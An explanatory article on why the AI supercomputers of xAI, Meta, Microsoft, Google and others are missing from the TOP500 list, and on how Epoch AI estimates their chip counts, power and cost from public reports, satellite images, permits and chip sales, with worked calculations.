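# Private AI supercomputers missing from the TOP500 list

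## What the TOP500 measures and why AI companies stay off it

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. Owners get a machine on the list by running a standard benchmark and submitting the score. For most of those years, the list was the main public record of which countries and institutions had large computers.

Many of the largest computers now belong to companies that train and run AI models, including xAI (now part of SpaceX), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies fill whole campuses with specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and such a campus is called an AI supercomputer or GPU cluster. The owners rarely submit scores to the TOP500, so the list includes national laboratories, universities and oil companies but very little of the computing power behind AI.

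The 68th TOP500 list came out on November 16, 2026. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, ranked first with 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). An exaflop/s is 10^18 floating-point operations per second, and a floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Next came El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all at US Department of Energy laboratories, and Germany's JUPITER Booster. The top ten had not changed since June. Only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts their share at 5.4%. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links the shortage of new systems to AI data centers, which are taking up the new hardware.

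In the TOP500's June 2026 data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), the first twenty places include Microsoft's Eagle at No. 7 and machines from two smaller AI cloud companies, Nebius at No. 15 and Core42 at No. 18, but nothing from xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Two large machines joined in November, and neither belongs to an AI company. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that HANGANG, at a Korean research institute, entered at No. 12. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, a Department of Energy machine, entered at No. 14. Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, would have been hard to overlook because it had 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

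### How the benchmark works

The TOP500 score comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that times a computer as it solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The equations are dense, meaning that nearly every equation involves every unknown.

HPL solves its equations by elimination, much as a school pupil would solve two equations. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them. Then it does the same with the second equation and the second unknown, and continues until the last equation has only one unknown. It then works backwards to fill in the values. Before each elimination step, it swaps equations so that the one it subtracts has the largest available coefficient for that unknown, which keeps rounding errors small. This method is called LU factorization with partial pivoting.

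The amount of arithmetic follows from the method. When k unknowns remain, one step changes about k² coefficients, and each change costs a multiplication and a subtraction. The sum of 2k² over all k from 1 to n is about (2/3)n³. The backward pass adds a term that grows only with n², which is negligible for large n. So the score is

(2/3)n³ ÷ running time in seconds.

The data file lists n = 37,647,359 for LineShine. Solving a system of that size takes about 3.56×10^22 operations. At 2.198×10^18 operations per second, that is about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours, on the whole machine. The table of coefficients alone fills about 11 petabytes of memory, at eight bytes per number. Eagle solved a much smaller system, with n = 11,796,480, and the same calculation gives a time of 33 minutes.

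Owners choose the problem size n, usually making it as large as memory allows. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four, so the processors spend more of the run calculating rather than waiting for data. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* calls the best speed Rmax and the problem size that produced it Nmax.

A third figure on the list, Rpeak, is the sum of the chips' data-sheet speeds rather than a measurement. LineShine reached 80% of its peak, Eagle 66%, Aurora 51% and Core42's Maximus-02 45%. Nearly all the figures circulating for private AI sites are peak figures, so comparing them with Rmax is misleading unless the comparison allows for this difference.

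In its call for participation, TOP500 requires an operation count of (2/3)n³ in 64-bit arithmetic. It excludes faster matrix multiplication algorithms, solutions in lower precision, and methods that emulate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. These restrictions make scores from 1996 and 2026 comparable, but they also rule out the low-precision circuits that make AI chips fast.

### Number formats and what a FLOP/s is worth

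A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number just over one. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need many digits because small errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and AI developers have moved from 32-bit formats to 16 bits and partly to 8. They sometimes use 4 bits to run finished models.

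Low-precision numbers take less memory and less time to move. A multiplier for them also takes up far less of a chip, so many more fit. Nvidia and its competitors design their chips with blocks called tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices of such numbers.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effect with two machines that sit close together on the list: Eagle, which Microsoft built from Nvidia's H100 chips, and Fugaku, a Japanese machine that has no GPUs. Their comparison sets a measured 64-bit score beside an 8-bit peak. With the 64-bit peaks from the data file put in between, it looks like this:

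| FLOP/s | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle ÷ Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL score, 64-bit | 5.6×10^17 | 4.4×10^17 | 1.3 |
| Peak, 64-bit | 8.5×10^17 | 5.4×10^17 | 1.6 |
| Peak, 8-bit | 2.9×10^19 | 4.3×10^18 | 6.7 |

Fugaku's figure rises eightfold between the second row and the third, as expected when eight short numbers fit in the space of one long one. Eagle's rises by a factor of 34, and its tensor cores account for the difference. The two machines are two places apart on the TOP500, but on paper Eagle is nearly seven times as powerful for AI work, a gap that their HPL scores don't show.

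Because so much depends on the number format, people who count AI chips use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit rate by 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s, the rate of a single H100. Eagle comes to about 14,400 H100e and Fugaku, with almost 159,000 processors, to about 2,200. The unit puts different chips on one scale, but it ignores memory and networking, which both matter a good deal in practice.

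Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 8-bit rate as 3.958×10^15 FLOP/s "with sparsity", twice the number in the definition. The chip can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighboring values in a matrix are zero, and the larger figure assumes that they are. Model developers seldom arrange their training that way, so the H100e uses the rate without sparsity, and Pilz and colleagues also leave sparsity out of their figures. The 8-bit rate without sparsity, 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s, is the same as the 16-bit rate with sparsity, which also appears in the data sheet.

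The owner of a site with 100,000 H100s could truthfully advertise 396 exaflop/s (8-bit, with sparsity), 198 (8-bit, without sparsity) or 99 (16-bit, without sparsity). At 64 bits, the figure would be about 6, based on the peak in Eagle's entry. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how a site compares with LineShine from a press release that gives only a number of "AI exaflops".

### Benchmarks closer to AI

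TOP500 also publishes a companion ranking, HPL-MxP, meant to account for low-precision computing. Its benchmark sets the same kind of problem as HPL but lets the machine do most of the elimination with short numbers, then refine the rough answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The resulting order differs considerably from the main list. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the summary of the June edition, El Capitan leads HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.6 times its HPL score, while LineShine comes fourth with 7.9 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its HPL score. The largest gain in the top ten was a factor of 24.4, achieved by CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's newer B200 chips. CHIE-4 ranks 21st on the main list but 7th on HPL-MxP, ahead of Finland's LUMI, whose HPL score is almost three times as high.

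HPL-MxP measures something that HPL misses, but it still fails as a census of AI computing because its entrants come from the same pool. Every machine in its top ten also ranks in the top 21 of the TOP500, and none belongs to an American cloud or AI company. The benchmark also tests equation solving, while training a language model puts different demands on memory and network.

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to real AI work. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. But entrants choose how many of their chips to use, so a result describes the hardware in that run, not the whole site. Entry is voluntary here too, so owners can still decline to take part, and Pilz and colleagues judge that neither benchmark has been widely adopted.

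### Why companies do not submit

Participation in the TOP500 is voluntary. TOP500's notes on the table refer to the most powerful systems "known to us", and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) refers to the machines that "happened to submit" results.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies stay off the list partly because they get little in return for running the benchmark, which takes up a machine and engineers that could be training models or serving customers. Companies also often stay vague about the number and size of their largest systems to avoid revealing their plans to competitors. When they do want publicity, they can write a blog post and choose which figures to include.

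A benchmark run on 200,000 H100s would cost about $800,000, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The size of the coefficient table, n², grows in proportion to the memory and so to the number of chips. The work grows with n³ and the speed with the number of chips, so the running time grows with the square root of the number of chips. Eagle needed 33 minutes with 14,400 chips, so a machine 14 times as large would need about two hours, or 400,000 GPU-hours. But a first attempt on a machine of this size would be unlikely to produce a score worth publishing, and a week of tuning and failed runs on all the chips would cost $67 million at the same price. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware of Colossus 1 at $7 billion. A company that spends that much on hardware could afford the week of tuning, but $67 million is a lot for a place in a ranking that its customers may never look at.

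Cost looks even less important given which firms did enter. Eagle's 33 minutes were worth about $16,000 on the same assumption. Nvidia put its own machine, Eos, on the list in November 2023, at No. 9. Nebius, Core42 and SoftBank are also on the list, and the Russian internet company Yandex has three machine-learning clusters between No. 107 and No. 172, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Most of these companies sell computing power or the equipment for it, so a good rank is advertising for them. xAI and OpenAI are known for their models, and people who buy chatbot subscriptions do not ask for HPL scores.

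That explanation does not fully fit Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power on an enormous scale but have no system near the top of the list. Part of the reason may be technical. Both companies design their own AI chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU, for number formats of 32 bits or fewer, and the TOP500 rules forbid the workarounds that could produce a 64-bit result on them. But both companies also own many Nvidia GPUs, which can run HPL.

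Secrecy explains more, because readers can work out a machine's chip count from its entry. Eagle's lists 2,073,600 cores. The TOP500 counts an H100 as 132 cores, and each of Microsoft's servers holds eight H100s and two 48-core processors, for a total of 1,152 cores. Dividing Eagle's total by that number gives exactly 1,800 servers, which hold 14,400 H100s. The same arithmetic gives 4,992 chips for Nebius's machine and 5,120 for Core42's. Pilz and colleagues used this kind of calculation to fill in chip counts in their dataset. An entry also lists the network, the year of installation and the power, though Microsoft left the power field blank.

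Eagle dates from 2023, and Microsoft has put no larger machine on the list in the three years since, despite spending heavily on AI data centers. It evidently saw no reason to set aside another half hour for the benchmark. Outsiders can't tell whether the company wants to hide its newer sites or simply doesn't care about the ranking, but the list omits them either way. A company's presence on the TOP500 is therefore a poor guide to its size, because the entry may describe only one of its many machines, at a time the company chose.

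### China's withdrawal and LineShine

Chinese machines are missing for a different reason. Their owners used to submit many systems but stopped, and Pilz and colleagues suppose that they wanted to reduce scrutiny and avoid sanctions. The timing fits this explanation well. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU only supercomputer*, the fastest Chinese systems disappeared from the submissions around 2021, after the United States had put the Sunway supercomputing center in Wuxi and the manufacturer Sugon on its entity list, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Pilz and colleagues date the end of all Chinese reporting to 2022.

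Two Chinese systems that specialists believe to be exascale, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers that competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work on supercomputers. Neither has ever appeared on the TOP500. For several years, therefore, the list understated China's conventional supercomputers as well as everyone's AI machines.

LineShine ended that silence in June 2026 by entering the list in first place, the first Chinese machine to lead since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. It uses Chinese-designed processors and no GPUs or other accelerators. The experts in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) saw the entry more as a display of self-sufficiency than as evidence about the AI race. The HPL-MxP result supports them, because a machine that gains so little from low precision is an odd choice for training large models.

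LineShine is an exception rather than part of a general Chinese return to the list. TOP500 noted in November that nobody had submitted another big Chinese system. The one Chinese newcomer that attracted attention, a China Telecom cloud platform, runs on Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, so it too advertises domestic hardware. According to OpenNET, the number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 30 to 18 in six months, which means that at least 13 of the 27 machines that dropped off were Chinese. China still holds 12% of the list's total performance, but LineShine alone accounts for about 11%.

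## Estimates compiled from public reports

Companies that stay off the TOP500 still announce their machines in blog posts, mention chip counts on earnings calls and describe the hardware in papers about their models. Pilz and colleagues compiled such reports for 2019 to early 2025 into a dataset of AI supercomputers. Market analysts already sold similar databases to subscribers but rarely disclosed their methods. The new dataset is free, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, hosts it.

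### What counts as one machine

A system qualifies if its AI chips are on one continuous campus and, on the day it begins operating, its theoretical performance is at least 1% of that of the largest known system. Theoretical performance is the number of chips times the peak rate of each, without sparsity, in the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats. The threshold was below 1,000 H100 equivalents until August 2024 and reached 2,000 in March 2025, when the largest known system, Colossus 1, had 200,000.

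Pilz and colleagues considered other boundaries. Counting by building would split machines whose fast network runs through several halls. A limit of a few miles would require exact locations, which are often secret. Testing whether a system can train a large model would require network details that owners almost never publish. The campus rule also has a drawback, because it counts each campus as a separate machine even though Google and OpenAI have trained models on chips at several campuses at once. Pilz and colleagues also include campuses with slow networks, reasoning that an owner can replace the network for 10–20% of the system's cost.

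### From web pages to entries

The team ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. They kept the top 10 to 30 results for each term, more than 20,000 web pages in total. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the name, chip type and chip count of every AI supercomputer on those pages. About 2,500 candidates remained after they removed duplicates. They collected further sources on each candidate with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. They checked more than 500 entries a second time, mainly the largest machines, the Chinese ones and the outliers.

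Other entries came from MLPerf results, a GPU rental site, newsletters and searches by two Chinese-speaking analysts. The team keeps its Chinese search method private because some Chinese websites lost their content or began serving malware after public reports cited them.

The team also used the TOP500, calculating chip counts from the core counts in its entries. This method gives 14,400 H100s for Eagle. They tested it on machines with known chip counts, then applied it to the lists from June 2014 to November 2024.

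The full collection had 825 entries, of which 470 went into the analysis:

| | Entries |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 825 |
| Too small, or unsuitable for another reason | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Possibly spread over several sites | −36 |
| Existence doubtful | −15 |
| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
| Used in the analysis | 470 |

The shares by owner and country are based on all 470 systems, but the growth rates are based on only the 57 that started work between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision.

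Many of these entries involve some guesswork. Amazon advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100 chips, and the cloud company Vultr offered "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips, so the team had to choose a number for each and explain the choice in a note. The starting date is usually the date of the first public report, which is probably a few weeks or months late.

### Power and cost, worked for Colossus 1

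Owners had reported the power of only 15% of the systems. For the others, Pilz and colleagues used a formula:

power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

Chip power is the manufacturer's maximum rating. The factor of 2.03 accounts for other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power draw divided by that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and power conversion losses. The team used a PUE of 1.10 for 2025.

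In March 2025, Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory. Both have a rating of 700 watts, so

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW.

The paper rounds this to 300 MW, about as much as 250,000 American households use.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) has since changed the factor for other equipment from 2.03 to 1.82, citing the same Nvidia server specifications. With the new factor, the estimate for Colossus 1 is 280 MW, the figure Epoch AI now gives in its data on power trends. The power of the machine's first stage, which had 100,000 H100s in 2024, was public at 150 MW. The formula gives 143 MW for that stage with the new factor and 159 MW with the old one, so the comparison favors neither.

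A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (updated in June 2026), draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It puts the 200,000-chip stage at 278 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling and conversion losses, so it does not confirm the 280 MW figure for the whole facility. Multiplying by the same PUE of 1.10 gives 306 MW, close to the paper's original result. The three figures for the whole facility, 280, 306 and 313 MW, differ by at most 12%. They agree this closely largely because Elon Musk had published the number and types of chips. Where the chip count is a guess, any error in it produces the same percentage error in the power estimate.

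Pilz and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the systems differ so much in size that a formula could be 20% too high for all of them and still correlate almost perfectly.

For hardware, the formula is

cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85.

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of the chips to the price of complete servers, and is based on three older Nvidia models. The network between servers makes up about 19% of the final cost, so the server price is multiplied by 1.23 (1 ÷ 0.81). The last factor, 0.85, reflects a 15% discount for large buyers. Together, the three factors make the hardware cost 1.71 times the list price of the chips. The dataset gives a hardware cost of $7.1 billion for Colossus 1, or $35,500 per chip, which implies a list price of about $20,700 per chip.

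The estimates are weakest on price because most suppliers do not publish wholesale prices and discounts are private. Google did not sell its TPUs, so the team inferred their price from comparable Nvidia chips. For Frontier, the formula gives $967 million, while Epoch AI's records list a reported cost of $620 million in 2025 dollars. US national laboratories tend to get unusually large discounts, which may account for much of the gap. Only 6% of the entries have a reported cost. Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus 1, that means a range of $2 billion to $22 billion, though its well-documented chips probably narrow it.

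Epoch AI's newer estimate of the capital cost for the same 200,000 chips is $10.5 billion. Unlike the $7 billion figure, it appears to include the building. At the $11.7 million per megawatt that Pilz and colleagues quote for data center construction, 278 MW would cost $3.3 billion, bringing the total to $10.4 billion. The close match may be partly luck, since xAI converted an old Electrolux factory rather than building from scratch.

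Colossus 1 has grown since the paper appeared. xAI added 30,000 B200s in July 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates 276,000 H100e, 340 MW of IT power and a cost of $12.9 billion. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use the whole site and announced that the site had more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 MW. These figures roughly agree with xAI's, which totaled 230,000 GPUs in earlier reports.

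### Growth, owners and countries

The leading systems grew at these yearly rates between 2019 and March 2025:

| | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

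Performance doubled about every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally to the growth. The team measured the trend at 16 bits because nearly all the systems support that format and few developers trained models at 8 bits early in the period. The 8-bit trend is almost the same, at 2.60× a year.

The performance of the top TOP500 machine has grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023. That seems too low, because the leader of the first list, in June 1993, scored 59.7×10^9 FLOP/s, and growth from there to LineShine's score averages 1.7× a year. Over six years, performance would increase 24-fold at 1.7× a year and almost 270-fold at 2.54×.

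Companies account for most of the difference. The performance of their leading systems grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for those of governments and universities. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the 16-bit performance of Colossus 1. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public institutions held most of the rest, and joint projects held a small share.

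The United States held about 75% of the dataset's 16-bit performance in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. In H100e, which credits each machine with its fastest format, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The American lead over China is then nearly eight to one. The paper's text gives it as "almost 9 times", which does not follow from these figures. The lead is larger in H100e because the American total nearly doubles when 8-bit rates replace 16-bit ones, while the Chinese total barely changes, perhaps because many Chinese owners announce a single performance figure without naming the format. All these figures are based on where the machines are located, and customers abroad can rent many of them.

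### How much the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They reached that figure by comparing their entries with several outside estimates.

One check on the dataset's coverage compared it with chip production. Public estimates suggest that Nvidia had made 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, and the dataset includes 830,000. The paper gives the coverage as 20–37%, although these rounded numbers yield 18–33%. Coverage was 18% for AMD's MI300 series, under 4% for Google's TPUs and zero for the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. Across all chip types it was 9–13%. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicity about successful projects, while Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and had less reason to describe them. The production figures are also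 rough, and the one for TPUs is based on an analyst's estimate for 2023 and the assumption that output was the same in 2024.

Coverage was similar when measured against company holdings, at about 15% for eight large firms combined, but it varied widely between them. The dataset includes 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta reported, or 43%. It includes about 20% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of the 180,000 that Apple is thought to own. For China, the team compared their 16-bit total with one from the market research firm IDC and found coverage of 10–20% in every year from 2020 to 2024.

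The team also looked for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for 12. This result is weaker than it looks, because three of the 12 machines are in the dataset only because of reports about the training run itself, and another three are unconfirmed matches. Three of the remaining six matches are for versions of Llama, which Meta presumably trained on the same pair of clusters. The dataset has no machine for GPT-4o or any of the three Claude models on the list, which were among the best-known models of the time.

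### Which findings survive

A dataset that misses four-fifths or more of its subject can still give a correct growth rate if it misses about the same share of the leading systems each year. If that share changes, the published intervals don't account for the resulting error, since they reflect only the scatter among known machines. For example, if the 2019 records were complete but the real leaders of 2025 were twice as large as the known ones, growth would have been about 2.8× a year, outside the interval of 2.35–2.74.

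The training runs provide a partial check on whether public reports missed a much larger machine. The performance that the largest runs required grew 3.4× a year, while the performance of the leading company machines grew 3.0× a year across number formats, a difference that is not statistically significant. Throughout the period, the largest known machines were about ten times as fast as the largest runs needed. The known machines are therefore enough to explain the models that appeared, though a larger, unreported one could have existed.

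Pilz and colleagues consider the shift from public to private owners robust because it is large and appears throughout the dataset. They add that they have probably understated it, since public institutions publish far more about their machines than companies do. Their argument that the shift is understated is convincing for 2025. If the dataset included every public machine but only 15% of the world's total capacity, the real public share would be about 2%, rather than the 15% in the dataset.

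The 2019 estimate is less certain because the paper has no coverage test by company for that year. If the team found only 15% of company capacity in 2019 as well, and all of the public machines, companies already owned about 80% rather than 40%, so the size of the rise remains uncertain. The change among the largest machines is better established. In 2019 the largest known AI supercomputers were Summit and Sierra, both at US Department of Energy laboratories, and by 2025 company machines were several times as large as any public one.

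The finding that the United States leads also looks reliable, because coverage of China was about as low as coverage overall. The size of the lead and how it changed over time are less certain. China's share seemed to climb to about 40% by early 2022 before it fell back, but Pilz and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this rise was real or a result of their thin data. They did not compare individual companies or chip types. Such comparisons would be misleading, since the dataset has 149,000 H100s for Meta and 8,000 for Google, which reflects how much each company published rather than how much it owned.

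### The dataset since 2025

Epoch AI renamed the dataset GPU Clusters in 2025 because many of the machines in it also do work unrelated to AI. For systems that started after 2024, it replaced the moving 1% threshold with a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e. An upgrade gets its own entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. Epoch AI lists Chinese systems without names and rounds their numbers to one significant digit to protect the sources.

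The filtered version of the dataset had 482 entries in June 2026, only 12 more than the paper analyzed. The last update came on March 13, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has since marked the dataset as deprecated and directs users to its AI Data Centers database. The coverage estimate of 10–20% still refers to March 2025. At least one of the paper's growth rates is also out of date. The paper reported that the power of leading systems doubled every 13 months, but Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

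## Estimates from satellite images, permits and chip sales

Epoch AI launched its AI Data Centers database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and by December 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The database can include a site whose owner has disclosed nothing. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how many chips can run inside. Analysts measure that equipment on satellite images, use it to estimate the site's electrical power, and then estimate the number of chips from the power.

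### Finding and recognizing a site

Most leads on data centers come from news reports, company announcements and other databases. Epoch AI, for example, learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its analysts searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

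From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the equipment that sets it apart. Cooling units, boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Diesel backup generators stand in rows beside it, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation is also nearby. In the United States, it looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables still come out of the building.

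Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they are taken often enough to be good for dating land clearing and new roofs. The analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less to count cooling fans.

Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the documents list the number of generators and how much power each can supply. If the generators can power the whole site, their total capacity is a fair estimate of its peak demand. But some sites, increasingly the largest ones, have much less backup capacity than that. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

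### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

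The cooling overhead allows for power supplies and lights, which also give off heat. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better information, Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

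144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

### From megawatts to H100e

Three more formulas lead from power to H100 equivalents:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

performance = chips × 8-bit FLOP/s per chip

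H100e = performance ÷ (1.979×10^15 FLOP/s)

The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and network parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside those servers. Multiplied together, they come to 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 B200 chips. Nvidia's data sheets give each B200 in this rack a maximum power of 1,200 watts and an 8-bit rate of 5×10^15 FLOP/s without sparsity. For 100 MW of IT power, the calculation is

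100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

47,900 × 5×10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 2.4×10^20 FLOP/s

2.4×10^20 ÷ (1.979×10^15) ≈ 121,000 H100e.

That is close to a real building of similar size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each of its eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 Blackwell chips (the B200 or its successor, the B300), equivalent to 127,000 H100s.

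Often nobody outside the company knows which chips are in a building, so Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever chips it was buying one quarter earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than an error in the power. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Filled with B200s, it would come to about 206,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which do much less arithmetic per watt, and arrives at 81,000. Epoch AI's estimates for other sites vary just as widely:

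| Site | Main chips | H100e per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 140,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 124,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 79,000 |
| Colossus 1, first 200,000 chips | Nvidia H100 and H200 | 72,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 48,000 |

Epoch AI's revision log, *AI data centers updates*, shows this effect. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its computing estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. It had replaced most of the assumed 910C chips with a mix that included Nvidia's heavily downgraded H20.

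Epoch AI estimates cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, the first 278 MW of Colossus 1 would cost $10.6 billion, so Epoch AI's figure of $10.5 billion includes a standard allowance for construction.

### Checks and failures

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW. Based on product specifications alone, cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment, but the errors found so far are smaller. When the analysts could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a chip count, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But they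 had tuned the model partly on those same comparisons, so it may do worse on a new site.

Epoch AI's analysts had six sources on power at Abilene, including company reports and their own cooling and chip calculations. These gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered. That is six times the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported earlier. The match is good evidence for the size of the site but a weaker test of the satellite method, because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's number.

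At first, the method failed badly at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove more heat per fan because water evaporates in them, and the model returned 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error of 50%. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI gives the site's first stage about 450,000 H100e, which would need roughly 360 MW at Abilene's power per H100e.

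The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which use outside air and have no obvious fans to count from above. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers the largest example, an Indiana site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It relies on regulatory filings, images of construction and an October 2025 interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI matched that number to the seven buildings it considered operational and estimated that they held 300,000 H100e. By October 2026 it counted 18 operational buildings, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e.

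Analysts also have to estimate when each building starts operating. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI assumes that a building is running five months after its roof is complete, but it added four months for the last two buildings. The clues are better at Horinger, where working cooling towers may have water vapor above them and spinning fans leave colored traces in satellite images, because the camera records different colors at slightly different moments. In March 2026, one Horinger building had its towers in place but no vapor, and a crane stood over it, so the analysts left it out. They added it in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

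The last two of Abilene's eight buildings are counted as operational from November 1, 2026. Oracle had given no date for them, so the date was extrapolated from how long an earlier building took to reach the same stage. A quarter of the site's 1,019,000 H100e depends on this extrapolation.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Even a perfect survey of known sites would not reveal how many sites are missing. For that, researchers need a total, and Epoch AI estimates one from sales of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these estimates uses different evidence for each manufacturer. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter and comments on which products brought it in, so the calculation is

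chips = computing revenue × share from that chip ÷ average price.

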